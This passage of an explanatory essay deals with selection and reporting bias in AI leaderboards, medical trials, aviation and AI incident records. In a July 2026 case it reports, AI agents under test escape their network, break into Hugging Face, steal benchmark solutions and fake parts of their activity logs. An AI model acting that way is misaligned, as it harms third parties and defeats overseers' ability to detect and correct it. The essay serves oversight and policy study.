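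The larger figures in the paper arise because its main simulation lets the variants differ in quality. Then the top score exceeds the average variant for two reasons: its owner picked a lucky variant, and its owner picked a good one. Let s be the standard error of a score, t the standard deviation of the variants' true scores, and c the constant for the best of N. If both luck and quality follow a bell curve, the expected top score exceeds the average variant by c√(s² + t²), which divides into

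luck = c · s²/√(s² + t²) and real quality = c · t²/√(s² + t²).

For 50 variants and 3,000 votes each, this gives:

| Spread of true scores (t) | Top score above the average variant | Part due to luck | Part due to real quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14 | 14 | 0 |
| 5 | 18 | 11 | 7 |
| 10 | 27 | 8 | 19 |
| 20 | 47 | 4 | 43 |

The more the variants really differ, the less luck contributes to the winner's score, because a good variant wins more often than a lucky one. In the last row, the paper would count the whole excess as selection bias (its approximate formula gives 56 points), although only 4 points of it are error in the published model's score. Arena is right about this, and a buyer who wants to know how well the published model wins votes gets a nearly accurate answer.

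The excess still misleads anyone comparing companies. Suppose company A's variants have an average true score of 1200 with a spread of 20 points, and company B's average 1210 with the same spread. Company A tests 20 variants and publishes the best, which has a true score of about 1236 on average. Company B submits only one. Company A's published model is usually better, and the leaderboard ranks the two models correctly, but company B could have found an even better model with the same number of tests. This is why it matters who knew about private testing, and why Arena and its critics disagree so sharply about it.

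### Learning what voters like

A model's real quality on Arena is its ability to win votes. A developer who picks the highest-scoring of many variants will therefore tend to get whatever Arena's visitors reward, which may include flattery or a particular style as well as accuracy.

Private tests also give developers data, because a developer that connects its model to Arena through its own servers sees every prompt that users send to that model. When the Cohere researchers ran three variants instead of one, the share of prompts they collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. Old prompts can help predict new ones, since 7.3% of the prompts the researchers received in December 2024 came up again word for word in January.

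*The Leaderboard Illusion* measured the effect of Arena data by training three copies of a small model on mixtures containing 0%, 30% and 70% of it. GPT-4o then judged each copy's answers against those of Llama-3.1-8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena. The copies won 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9% of the comparisons, respectively. Their accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark unrelated to Arena, was 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%. Raising the share of Arena data from 0% to 70% more than doubled the win rate on ArenaHard without improving general knowledge.

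Arena rightly objected that ArenaHard is a fixed test with an AI judge, so the result doesn't show that a model would gain as much with human voters. But ArenaHard's rankings agree closely with Arena's, and the experiment suggests how private testing could cause drift, with each round supplying material for training the next version towards the same score. New votes would not correct this, because the new voters would like the same things.

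The two sides also disagreed about how much of the data goes to open models. Arena put the share at 40.9% and accused the researchers of counting only 8.8%. The revised paper gives 29.7% for models whose weights anyone can download and 8.9% for fully open-source ones. The total, 38.6%, is close to Arena's figure. The remaining 61.4% goes to proprietary models.

### How quickly fresh votes remove the luck

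Suppose the top-scoring of 50 equally good variants has a score that is 14 points too high after 3,000 test votes. Votes from new users after release are not biased in its favour, so they move the score towards its true value. If Arena pools the test votes with the new ones, the bias shrinks in proportion to the test votes' share of the total, to 7 points after 3,000 new votes and 1.4 points after 27,000. If Arena drops the test votes, the bias disappears at once, though the score is noisier until enough new votes come in.

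Arena's argument that the bias goes to zero is therefore correct in the long run. But a launch announcement usually quotes the score on the day of release, when the bias is largest, and most readers won't check the score a month later. The argument also holds only if the tested and released models are the same, which was not true of Llama 4.

In its reply, Arena said that if a developer had tested more than ten models in parallel, it would mark the score as provisional until 2,000 fresh votes had come in. It adopted a broader rule. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, since 18 September 2025 Arena has put a "preliminary" tag on any model that its developer tested anonymously before release. The tag stays until the model has "enough fresh votes", but the published rule doesn't include a number.

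### What the rules allow now

Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, the site's policy as of 30 April 2026, treats public and unreleased models differently. Once Arena starts testing a public model, nobody can pause or stop the test. Arena publishes the score when the test ends, so it is as likely to publish a bad result as a good one.

A developer can withdraw an unreleased model from testing at any time. If the test runs to the end, Arena shares the result privately with the developer and removes the model from the site. The policy now states that all providers may test multiple variants, within the limits of the system. It sets no maximum and does not require anyone to disclose how many variants a company tried, so this part of the channel is still one-sided.

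In its technical note, Arena argued that the bias must be tiny because every model had at least 3,000 votes. The 2026 policy requires only 1,000, although it says that models typically get more. With 1,000 votes each, the best of 27 equally good variants would score 22 points too high.

The policy does address the Llama 4 problem. A developer may let users try a model on Arena and have a preliminary score listed before the model's general release. But it must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release, and make that model available within two weeks. If the two differ, Arena removes the model until it can run a new test. Developers must also keep a listed model accessible for at least 30 days.

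*The Leaderboard Illusion* mainly proposed forbidding retraction, so that every variant's score would stay public, including those from private tests. This resembles the registration of clinical trials. Readers could see how many attempts there had been and how close the scores were, although publishing them all would not remove the luck from the highest one. A reader who saw 27 scores between 1190 and 1215, for example, would know not to take the top one at face value.

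A second proposal was a strict public limit on private tests, such as three variants at a time per provider. With 1,000 votes each, the top score among three equally good variants is about 9 points too high, compared with 22 for 27 variants. But a limit on simultaneous tests does little if a provider can test three variants each week for nine weeks. The limit would have to cover all the variants tested before a launch, which the paper also recommends.

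Under these rules, companies might avoid testing early or unusual versions because they would have to publish every score, and Arena's users would then see fewer new models. Counting only votes cast after release would leave developers free to experiment and would keep lucky pre-release results out of the published score. It would not equalise the number of attempts companies make or the amount of data they collect.

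Arena did accept a related request to be open about which models it stops testing. The researchers had found that 205 of the 243 public models were receiving almost no votes, but only 47 were on the official list of retired models. Arena now lists every retired model publicly.

### Hidden attempts on fixed benchmarks

Fresh votes can't help on an ordinary benchmark, where the questions stay the same. A model that happens to do well on those questions keeps that advantage for as long as people use the benchmark. A reader who suspects a developer of testing many variants can't correct the score, because the reader doesn't know how many the developer tested.

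*How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) calculates how many variants a developer could have tried before its lead over a given competitor stopped being convincing, rather than guessing how many it did try. The calculation starts with z, the lead divided by its standard error. For a single attempt, a z above 1.64 is convincing by the usual standard, because two equally good models would produce such a lead only 5% of the time.

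Suppose a model leads with a z-score of 2.5. The probability that luck alone would produce at least one such lead is 0.6% with one attempt, 3.1% with five independent attempts, and 15% with 27. At a 5% threshold, the lead is convincing only if there were at most eight independent attempts.

Real variants are not independent. Developers usually make them by training the same base model in slightly different ways, so they get mostly the same questions right and wrong. If the benchmark suits one variant, it probably suits the others too, so testing them all is less likely to produce an outlier by luck than testing the same number of independent models. If the variants were identical copies that answered a fixed set of questions identically, testing 27 of them would give the same best score as testing one.

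For each published lead, Yang and Chen's sensitivity curve gives the largest number of attempts at which the lead would still be convincing, at every level of correlation between the hidden variants. For the lead in the example, the curve would start at eight attempts if the variants' leads were independent, and rise without limit as the variants became identical. Using Meta's 27 variants as a reference, Yang and Chen find that 27 related variants count as 5 to 19 independent attempts across a range of plausible correlations. That raises the required z from 1.64 to between 2.3 and 2.8, compared with 2.9 for 27 independent attempts.

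Suppose two models each solve about 80% of 500 tasks, and the correlation between their scores is 0.5. The standard error of the difference is then 1.8 percentage points. A lead of 3 points would be convincing after one attempt, but after 27 related attempts the developer would need a lead of 4 to 5 points.

The correlation among the hidden variants is hard to estimate, even from similar public models. In one family of five models that Yang and Chen trained, the correlation across all questions was about 0.90. But the leaderboard they studied ranks models by a simple average over several benchmarks, and when they averaged two benchmarks this way, the correlation was only 0.46. One benchmark had 1,319 mathematics problems and the other had 14,042 multiple-choice questions. Each counts for half of the score, so the shorter, noisier one causes about 91% of the random variation. The models also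 happened to differ more on the mathematics. When they treated whole subjects in the multiple-choice test, instead of single questions, as the random element, the correlation rose to 0.92. Someone could therefore make almost any number of attempts look harmless by choosing a convenient correlation.

They also checked the 394 gaps between neighbouring models on an early version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranked 395 models by their answers to 28,659 questions. In 391 cases, the lead was too small to be convincing even if the developer had made only one attempt. The median z was 0.17. If 395 models are spread over 40 percentage points, neighbours are a tenth of a point apart on average, and no benchmark of this size could separate them. These small leads are therefore weak evidence about cheating, and they don't make the leaderboard worthless, since the first model may still be clearly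 better than the fiftieth.

Hidden attempts matter for the few leads that pass the ordinary test. The third-ranked model's lead over the fourth would no longer be convincing if its developer had tried three or more variants. The top model's lead had a z of 2.61, and whether it would still pass depends on how similar any hidden variants were. On a later version of the leaderboard, one lead with a z of 3.01 passed every correction tried. Even then, the test shows only that some variant from that developer, not necessarily the submitted one, is better than the competitor.

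### The winner's curse when nobody hides anything

The top score on a leaderboard is likely to be too high even if every developer submits only one model. When many models have similar scores, the one in first place has usually had some luck with the questions. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) estimates the size of this effect by repeatedly ranking the models on random samples of the benchmark's tasks.

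Their main example is a 173-entry snapshot of the leaderboard for SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks. They drew 268 tasks at random, allowing repeats, ranked all the models on them, and noted how far the winner's score on the sample exceeded its score on the full benchmark. They repeated this 5,000 times and averaged the results. Because smaller samples are noisier, they multiplied the average by √(268/500), or 0.73, to find the bias for the full 500 tasks.

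The samples have to be smaller than the benchmark because the gaps between the published scores are partly luck. With full-size samples, the calculation would treat those gaps as real and favor the current leader too much over models that may be just as good. With fewer tasks, the noise is large compared with the small gaps, so the wins are spread among closely matched models.

The two models that shared first place had scored 79.2%. Xu and colleagues estimate that this was 0.9 points too high, which gives a corrected score of 78.3%. The correction is only about half the standard error of one model's score, partly because all the models attempted the same tasks, but it is large compared with the usual gain in the top score. The top score rose 13 times during 2025, by a median of 0.8 points, and seven of those increases were smaller than the estimated bias.

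The same samples show how uncertain the order is. The two leaders came first in only 30.5% and 29.0% of them, and the third-ranked model in 26.4%. Xu and colleagues calculated a range of ranks for each model that covers at least 80% of its results, then grouped models whose ranges overlapped. Both leaders' ranges ran from first to sixth place, and 13 of the 173 models fell into the top group. On this evidence, a buyer has little reason to pay more for the first of those 13 than for the last.

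Across 14 benchmarks, the correction to the first-place score ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points and was above one point on seven of them. On 12 of the 14, the top group contained more than one model. To check the method, Xu and colleagues used half of each benchmark's tasks to choose the winner and the other half to estimate its true score. The winner's score was off by an average of 2.38 points before the correction and 0.73 afterwards. In a simulation of SWE-bench Verified with known true scores, the correction reduced the average bias from 1.41 points to 0.21.

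The method uses only the models on the leaderboard. If a company tried 27 variants and submitted one, the other 26 are missing from the samples, so the corrected score can still be too high. The method also can't detect faulty tests or memorised answers, since those affect every random sample in the same way. Yang and Chen's curve accounts for the hidden variants but requires an assumption about how correlated they are, so a careful reader would want both the corrected score and the curve.

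A larger benchmark also reduces the bias, but slowly. The bias is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of tasks, so cutting it from 0.9 points to 0.3 on SWE-bench Verified would take about 4,500 tasks of the same kind.

### Better measurement leaves less to exploit

Adding tasks or votes doesn't remove every source of error. When a language model does the judging, the result also depends on which model is used and how its instructions are worded. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, shows that ordinary error bars leave out this source of error. They narrow as questions are added, even though the error from the choice of judge stays the same size.

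A developer can exploit that error by testing several variants and picking the one that a particular judge scores highest. Suppose the judge's biases shift each variant's score up or down by about 4 points, however many questions the benchmark has. The top-scoring variant out of ten equally good ones will then score about 6 points too high. If the score is an average from four judges with independent biases, the typical shift falls to about 2 points and the advantage to about 3.

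Messing's method is to run a small pilot with several judges, prompts and settings, measure how much each contributes to the variation, and spend the budget on whatever contributes most. On AILuminate, a safety benchmark, differences between three judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the overall result, while prompt wording accounted for less than 0.5%. Using three judges and three prompts instead of one of each cut the standard error by 49%, at nine times the cost. A far larger design, at 120 times the cost, reduced it by only another 5%.

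He also applied the method to data from Chatbot Arena, with AI judges in place of the voters. With better measurement, the range that developers could exploit shrank by about 43%, and the judges agreed with human voters on individual comparisons 5.5 percentage points more often. These gains depend on the judges having different tastes. The experiment with 14 lenient judges showed that a panel whose members share a weakness will still reward a variant that exploits it.

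## Safety incident reports and what their absence shows

Safety incident reports carry only bad news, like calls to a complaint line. The average satisfaction of callers makes a company look worse than it is, but the number of calls makes it look better, because unhappy customers who don't call aren't counted. Safety records are usually counts, so they can make an organisation look safer than it is even though every report is bad news.

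The bias arises because the people who know about an incident often have something to lose by reporting it. A nurse who reports giving the wrong dose risks disciplinary action. An AI developer that reports losing control of a model risks lawsuits and stricter rules, while a competitor that had the same accident and kept quiet risks neither unless somebody finds out.

### What an incident count contains

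The number of reports in a given period is

use × incident rate × chance of detection × chance of reporting.

Use is the amount of activity, such as the number of tasks AI agents attempt. The incident rate is the number of incidents per unit of use. The chance of detection is the share of incidents that somebody notices, and the chance of reporting is the share of noticed incidents that somebody records.

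Suppose AI agents attempt 10 million tasks in each of two years. In the second year they cause half as many incidents, and a new law makes developers four times as likely to report the ones they notice.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 10 million | 10 million |
| Incidents per million tasks | 20 | 10 |
| Incidents | 200 | 100 |
| Chance of detection | 50% | 50% |
| Chance of reporting | 10% | 40% |
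| Reports | 10 | 20 |

The number of reports doubles even though the number of incidents halves, so the rise in reports does not mean that danger grew. If use had also tripled in the second year, there would have been 300 incidents and 60 reports. Total harm would then have grown even though each task had become safer.

The opposite error is to treat a developer's short incident record as evidence of safety. Suppose developer A has 100 incidents in a year, notices 10 and reports 2. Developer B, with the same amount of use, has 40 incidents, notices 32 and reports 24. Judged by public reports, A looks twelve times as safe as B, though it had two and a half times as many incidents.

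A lack of incident reports is reassuring only to the extent that incidents get reported. If incidents occur independently, a developer that averages three reports a year still has a 5% chance of a year with none. So if every incident is reported, a year without reports rules out an average above three incidents a year at the usual 95% confidence level. If only 6% are reported, it rules out only an average above 50.

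The count alone is not enough to separate the four factors. Finding out how many incidents are missing requires searching for them independently of the reporting system, as medical researchers have done many times.

### How much goes unreported in medicine

Doctors in many countries can report suspected adverse drug reactions to a national agency. Hazell and Shakir (2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that measured how many reactions went unreported. According to *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings*, the studies compared reports with the reactions that researchers knew or expected to have occurred, based on monitoring in hospitals and general practices. The median underreporting rate was 94%, which *Why are there deadly drugs?* cites as evidence of false reassurance about medicines.

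If 94% of reactions go unreported, the true number is about 17 times the number of reports. But the middle half of the studies ranged from 82% to 98%, which corresponds to multipliers from about 6 to 50, so a reader can't correct one country's count with another country's multiplier.

Severe reactions can go unreported too. Toxic epidermal necrolysis, in which large areas of skin detach, is hard for a hospital to overlook, yet Canada's national monitoring programme received reports of only 4% of the country's 674 cases over six years. At one Australian hospital, reports were filed for 71.6% of 81 patients with severe skin reactions. If the same reaction were equally common in both places, it would appear about eighteen times as common in reports from the Australian hospital.

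Much of the under-reporting of milder reactions happens because nobody detects them. *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions in Finland* surveyed 132 health professionals, 62% of whom said they had always reported the reactions they suspected. But more than half of that 62% had never suspected one. Among the 89 respondents who had, only 44% had always reported, so the 62% figure overstates how consistently staff reported the reactions they suspected.

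The main US evidence on hospital harm in general comes from the health department's inspector general. HHS OIG's *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012) followed up adverse events that an earlier study had found among Medicare patients, most of whom are over 65. According to PSNet, a US government site on patient safety, 13.5% of patients in the earlier study had such events. The inspector general's staff found about 14% of the events in the hospitals' own reporting systems.

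All 189 hospitals in the survey had a reporting system. According to Fierce Healthcare, administrators said staff had not recognised 61% of the events as reportable, and that another 25% were of kinds staff normally reported but had not reported this time. (The article calls these shares of the unreported events, but they and the 14% that staff did report add up to 100% of all events.) Fear of punishment was therefore not the only obstacle, and a promise of immunity would do little to make staff report events they don't think are reportable.

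Counts from these systems can also rise for reasons largely unrelated to danger. In Ghana, reports of drug reactions rose from 13 to 126 per million people between 2012 and 2018 (Buabeng, Dsane-Aidoo and colleagues, 2023, *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions*). Medicines are unlikely to have become ten times as dangerous in six years, so better reporting is the likelier cause.

The American figures are more ambiguous. Reports of serious reactions rose 2.6-fold between 1998 and 2005, four times as fast as outpatient prescriptions. That implies prescriptions rose by about 40%, so reports per prescription rose about 1.9-fold. Riskier drugs could explain that increase, as could doctors reporting more of the reactions they saw.

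### Why pilots report their own mistakes

Aviation has done more than medicine to reduce the risk of reporting an incident. In 1974 a TWA airliner struck a mountain on its approach to Washington. United Airlines had earlier reported an incident that foreshadowed the crash, but the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), said it did not know what to do with the information, according to the pilots' association AOPA. The FAA then tried to collect such warnings itself, with little success. In 1976 it handed the task to NASA, which cannot punish pilots.

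Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can use the Aviation Safety Reporting System to describe anything they think compromised safety. The FAA calls the system voluntary, confidential and non-punitive, and may not use the reports in enforcement, except for information about accidents and crimes, which the programme excludes.

A pilot who reports also gets limited immunity. If the FAA learns of a violation from another source, it can still find that the pilot broke a rule, but it waives the penalty if the violation was unintentional, the pilot sent the report within ten days, and the pilot had no violation on record from the previous five years. NASA (2021) lists the last two conditions in a presentation. A pilot who flew at the wrong altitude therefore has a reason to report it promptly, since the FAA may hear about it from someone else.

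Confidentiality has this effect only if people trust it. In 2012 the programme's director told the business-aviation association NBAA (2012) that the programme had never revealed a reporter's identity in 36 years and a million reports. It was then receiving more than 60,000 reports a year. It received 92,228 in 2015, according to NASA (2016), and 94,302 in 2017, according to AOPA.

This growth did not mean flying had become more dangerous. No passenger died in an accident on a large US airline between February 2009 and April 2018. Most reports describe near misses or small errors, which an organisation can use to fix a problem before anyone dies. For example, the programme's director credited its reports with the "sterile cockpit" rule, which bans non-essential conversation during critical phases of flight.

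An organisation with many reports may therefore be safer than one with few, because its staff notice more problems and it can act on them. In a study of drug errors in eight hospital units, Amy Edmondson (1996) found that better-led units had more errors on record, and she concluded that their staff were more willing to admit mistakes. Eight units are too few to establish the pattern, and a high count can also come from a dangerous organisation with honest staff.

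The aviation figures do not prove that the reporting system made flying safe. NASA describes it as one of 185 sources of information that the FAA and the industry use to monitor risk. The reports are also a poor basis for estimating how often a problem occurs, because people choose what to report and, according to the FAA's *Business Rules*, fewer than 20% of reports enter the database. For accidents, the United States relies on mandatory investigation by a separate agency.

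### What news databases count

AI has no equivalent system, so the best-known public counts rely heavily on the press. The AI Incident Database, which began in 2020, accepts links to news stories and other public accounts of harm. Its editors review the submissions and group accounts of the same event into one incident. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs an AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor that automates much of this work. Its software searches news worldwide for stories about harm from AI and groups those that seem to describe the same event.

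In both cases, whether an event is reported depends partly on whether a journalist finds it interesting. Journalists are more likely to cover a famous company than an obscure one, and a new kind of failure than a familiar one. The thousandth fraud with a cloned voice may get no coverage, so a harm can appear to level off in a database because it has become too common to be news. An error that affects no one outside a company won't make the news unless the company or an employee discloses it.

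The count can also rise because newspapers assign more reporters to AI. Stanford University's AI Index for 2025 counted 233 incidents from the AI Incident Database for 2024, 56% more than for 2023. If use of AI doubled in that time, recorded incidents per use fell by 22%. Safer systems or less complete coverage could explain that drop, and the database doesn't show which.

These collections are still useful as catalogues, because one well-documented case is enough to show that a type of failure can happen, however many similar cases never reached the press.

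### Who noticed the Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were working on a hacking benchmark inside OpenAI's network, without the filters that normally stop models from attacking computer systems. They found a previously unknown software flaw, used it to reach the internet, and stole test solutions from Hugging Face's database.

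Hugging Face, the victim, was the first to disclose the attack. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes how the company's monitoring flagged the intrusion. The company had reported the attack to law enforcement but did not know whose model was responsible. Its staff first tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. The staff then used an open-weight model on their own machines to work through more than 17,000 recorded events.

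Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that its models were responsible. It said that its own security team had also discovered the unusual activity, but did not say when. It also said that Hugging Face had already started containing the attack when the two teams connected. Sources told Reuters that OpenAI did not notice for a week, according to a letter from several states' attorneys general (Iowa Attorney General, 2026). OpenAI may have detected the attack independently, but the public first learned of it from the victim. If the agents had attacked a company with weaker monitoring, the public might have learned of it much later or not at all.

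The search that followed turned up more cases. On 28 July OpenAI said its models had also used publicly exposed passwords or keys to enter four accounts on other services during the attack, and a few more during other evaluations. Anthropic and Meta then disclosed that their systems had gained unauthorised access to other organisations. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, Reuters linked OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May, which the company had not disclosed. OpenAI later released six reports of worrying model behaviour, described in CBS News' *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior*.

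A chart of these cases by publication date would show a surge after July. Some of the increase came from people looking harder, since the German case was already months old when it was published. More capable agents may also have caused more incidents, but readers cannot tell from the number of announcements how much each cause contributed.

Outside investigators saw only part of the evidence. OpenAI gave the evaluation groups METR and Redwood Research access to study what the agents had done. Their investigation covered only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI acknowledged noticing irregular activity in May. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well the company's safeguards had worked or how it had responded. The Decoder reports that METR has since called for independent investigations of root causes, in which researchers could rerun the models, read complete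 transcripts and interview staff.

The investigators found that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs. If more capable models are better at this, detection will become less likely as models improve, and a developer could record fewer incidents even as more occur. When agents can alter the logs, a lack of alerts does not show that no incidents happened.

### What developers must report

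Legislators have begun to require reports, with different thresholds and deadlines:

| Law | Who must report | Deadline | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers of such models | 72 hours | January 2027 |
| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ operations | "Without undue delay" | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 |

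A voluntary EU code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, turns the vague European deadline into limits of two to 15 days. For example, a serious cybersecurity breach involving a model requires a first report within five days. However, the AI Act exempts research and testing on models before they reach the market, so it is less clear how far the reporting duty covers incidents with unreleased models.

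The American laws require reporting in fewer cases. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, explain that California, New York and Illinois all define a "critical safety incident" the same way. Three of the definition's four categories require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage. As far as anyone knows, the Hugging Face intrusion caused none of these harms.

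The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it and show a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena think the intrusion may meet some of these conditions but doubt that it clearly meets all of them. The agents bypassed restrictions, but the information public in July did not clearly show that they had tried to hide this. The later finding about faked logs strengthens the case for deception. The increase in catastrophic risk is harder to show from one attack with limited damage.

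A California emergency-services official told a legislative hearing in August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. Arnold and Llerena object that such a threshold defeats the purpose of reporting. Nobody can establish whether a model acted deceptively without an investigation, but under these laws the developer needs the answer before it knows whether it must report. They propose a lower threshold that would cover any event that would change people's understanding of the risks, even if it harmed nobody.

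California also requires large developers to send a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, normally every three months, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. This duty applies whether or not an incident occurs, so a missing summary is easier to notice than a missing incident report. But Arnold and Llerena warn that a developer can reduce what it has to disclose by assessing less if a law leaves the assessments optional or sets no minimum standard for them.

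These laws have not yet produced official counts. California's first annual summary of incidents is due in January 2027, when New York's reporting duty begins. The emergency-services office must leave out of the summary anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety, according to the text of SB 53 on CounselStack. The chair of the California Assembly's privacy committee said in August that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law. A low number in the first summary could mean few incidents, a narrow definition of an incident or poor compliance.

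### The price of disclosure

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general sued OpenAI, alleging that its lack of safeguards led to the hack, according to CalMatters' *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026). The suit is about the hack rather than its disclosure, and investigators might have traced the attack to OpenAI anyway. But a developer whose incident no outsider has noticed can now see that announcing it may be followed by a lawsuit. Arnold and Llerena point out that under voluntary reporting, companies that share information face more scrutiny than those that don't.

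A duty that applies to every developer reduces this disadvantage. OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but asked California to strengthen it after the hack (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

Aviation's offer of confidentiality and immunity would be harder to copy. Tens of thousands of people report to NASA each year, so an account without names rarely identifies anyone. Only a handful of companies build the most advanced AI models, and a description of an unusual incident may reveal which one was involved. Arnold and Llerena suggest letting companies combine and anonymise their reports, which protects them better but removes details that other developers could learn from. The aviation programme also excludes accidents and crimes, so its immunity would be a poor model for a break-in at another company and would better suit near misses, such as an agent that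 finds a way out of its test environment but does no damage.

### Employees who could speak

Staff often know about problems that their employer has not reported. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements that barred them for life from criticising the company. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. The agreements also forbade them to reveal the restriction, so an outsider could easily have mistaken former employees' silence for satisfaction. After the news site Vox published the terms, OpenAI dropped the ban on criticism and released most former employees from it. The company said it had never taken back anyone's earned shares.

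That clause made reporting less likely among the people with the most information. How much criticism it suppressed is unknown. Some former employees spoke anyway, including Daniel Kokotajlo, who refused to sign even though he expected to lose most of his family's wealth.

Whistleblower laws usually protect reports of illegal conduct, but much of what worries AI researchers is legal. SB 53 also protects employees who disclose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, even if nobody has broken the law. It requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel for such concerns. These protections apply only to employees whose work involves assessing or managing critical safety risks, so an engineer on another team who discovers that a monitoring system has failed may have to rely on more general laws.

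### Outsiders who look for flaws

Independent testers can find weaknesses before an incident occurs. They have less to lose than the developer from a bad result, but the developer can suspend their accounts for breaking its terms of use, and they may fear prosecution under anti-hacking laws. These risks discourage testers from looking for weaknesses as well as reporting them, so fewer are likely to be found.

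Longpre, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, propose rules for reporting flaws in general-purpose AI, modelled on practice in software security. Testers would submit a standard form with enough detail for somebody else to reproduce the flaw, and would follow agreed rules of conduct. In return, developers would promise not to take legal action against good-faith research and would accept reports about a broad range of problems. (Some software companies also pay for such reports.)

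They also want a shared centre to pass reports on to every company affected, because the same weakness often exists in several models. If a prompt that defeats one chatbot's safeguards also works on four others, a private report to one developer leaves the other four exposed. The centre would have to control who sees the details until developers had fixed the flaw, since publishing the details immediately would also help attackers.

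Such a programme would mostly help detect problems in products that outsiders can use. One of the models in the Hugging Face attack was an internal prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, so independent testers could not have examined it beforehand without special access.

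## What a symmetric channel requires

Employees, nurses and outside testers can usually report bad news if they are willing to bear the cost. A channel is symmetric only if the cost does not decide what reaches the record:

P(recorded | favourable) = P(recorded | unfavourable).

The left side is the chance that a favourable verdict enters the record, and the right side is the chance that an unfavourable one does. If verdicts come as scores, the chance must be the same for every score, but it may differ between products. If 5% of one assistant's users and 0.5% of another's leave a rating, and their opinion doesn't affect whether they do, both averages are unbiased and comparable, though the second is noisier.

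Checking whether a channel is symmetric requires a second source that covers everyone or a random sample. One can then compare the share of favourable verdicts that reached the record with the share of unfavourable ones that did.

### Why a negative button is not enough

In the first example, 60% of the 10,000 users were satisfied. Suppose 2% of the satisfied users press thumbs up and 2% of the dissatisfied users press thumbs down, but thumbs down opens a form that asks what went wrong, and the product discards the rating if the user closes the form. If three in four close it, the product records 120 thumbs up and 20 thumbs down, or 86% approval, the same as before. Saving the rating before the form opens would bring the figure back to 60%.

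A penalty that follows negative feedback is harder to remove than a difference in the effort of giving it. Buyers and sellers on eBay used to rate each other as positive, neutral or negative, with the same effort for each choice. *Adverse Selection or Moral Hazard, An Empirical Study* (Hui, Saeedi and Sundaresan, 2018) reports how sellers in the electronics category responded when the buyer rated first. Sellers gave the buyer a negative or neutral rating 37% of the time after receiving one themselves, but only 0.04% of the time after receiving a positive rating. Buyers who expected this retaliation had good reason not to leave a rating after a bad transaction.

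### Registering a trial before its result exists

If researchers commit to reporting a test before anyone knows its result, the result cannot affect whether they report it. Medicine has used such commitments the longest. Drug companies must register with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) every trial they intend to use in an application, state in advance how they will measure success, and submit the results. The FDA's files therefore provide the second source for the symmetry check.

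*Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) compared the FDA's review files on 74 trials of 12 antidepressants with what medical journals published about those trials.

| FDA's verdict | Trials | Published, in agreement with the FDA | Published as positive against the FDA's verdict | Unpublished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
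| Positive | 38 | 37 | – | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 3 | 11 | 22 |

Positive trials were published as positive 97% of the time, but other trials were published as not positive only 8% of the time. A doctor who read every article would have found that 94% of trials succeeded, when the true figure was 51%. Turner and colleagues could not tell whether companies had failed to submit the missing trials or journals had rejected them.

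The drugs also looked stronger than they were. Their average advantage over a placebo, measured in standard deviations, was 0.41 in the journals and 0.31 in the FDA's files. The published trials alone averaged 0.37 by the FDA's figures. Unpublished trials therefore account for about 0.06 of the 0.10 excess, and the remaining 0.04 comes from articles that reported a trial more favourably than the FDA did. A rule requiring every trial to be published would have removed only about 60% of the bias unless it also fixed which result counted as the main one.

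Readers could hardly have found the gap on their own. *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials* uses the same data, in which the share of unpublished trials ranged from zero for fluoxetine to 67% for bupropion. This uneven publication distorted comparisons between drugs as well as their average effect. The usual visual check for small trials with suspiciously large effects showed no sign of a problem for any of the drugs.

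Since 2005 journals have required researchers to register clinical trials, and a 2007 law requires them to report the results. Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) updated the original study with 30 trials of four newer antidepressants. Journals reported 47% of the negative trials faithfully, up from 11% for the older drugs (the original study's figure was 3 in 36, or 8%). They overstated the average effect by 0.05, or 21% of the FDA's figure, down from 0.10, or 32%, for the older drugs.

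In the update's list of trials, publication closely followed registration. All 22 trials with a public registry number were published, though the articles on two of them conflicted with the FDA's verdict. Six of the eight trials without a number were never published, and all six were negative. This does not prove that registration led to the others being published, because the unregistered trials may have been older. They were also smaller, with about 360 participants on average compared with 495, which makes them easier to forget.

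### Heart trials before and after registration

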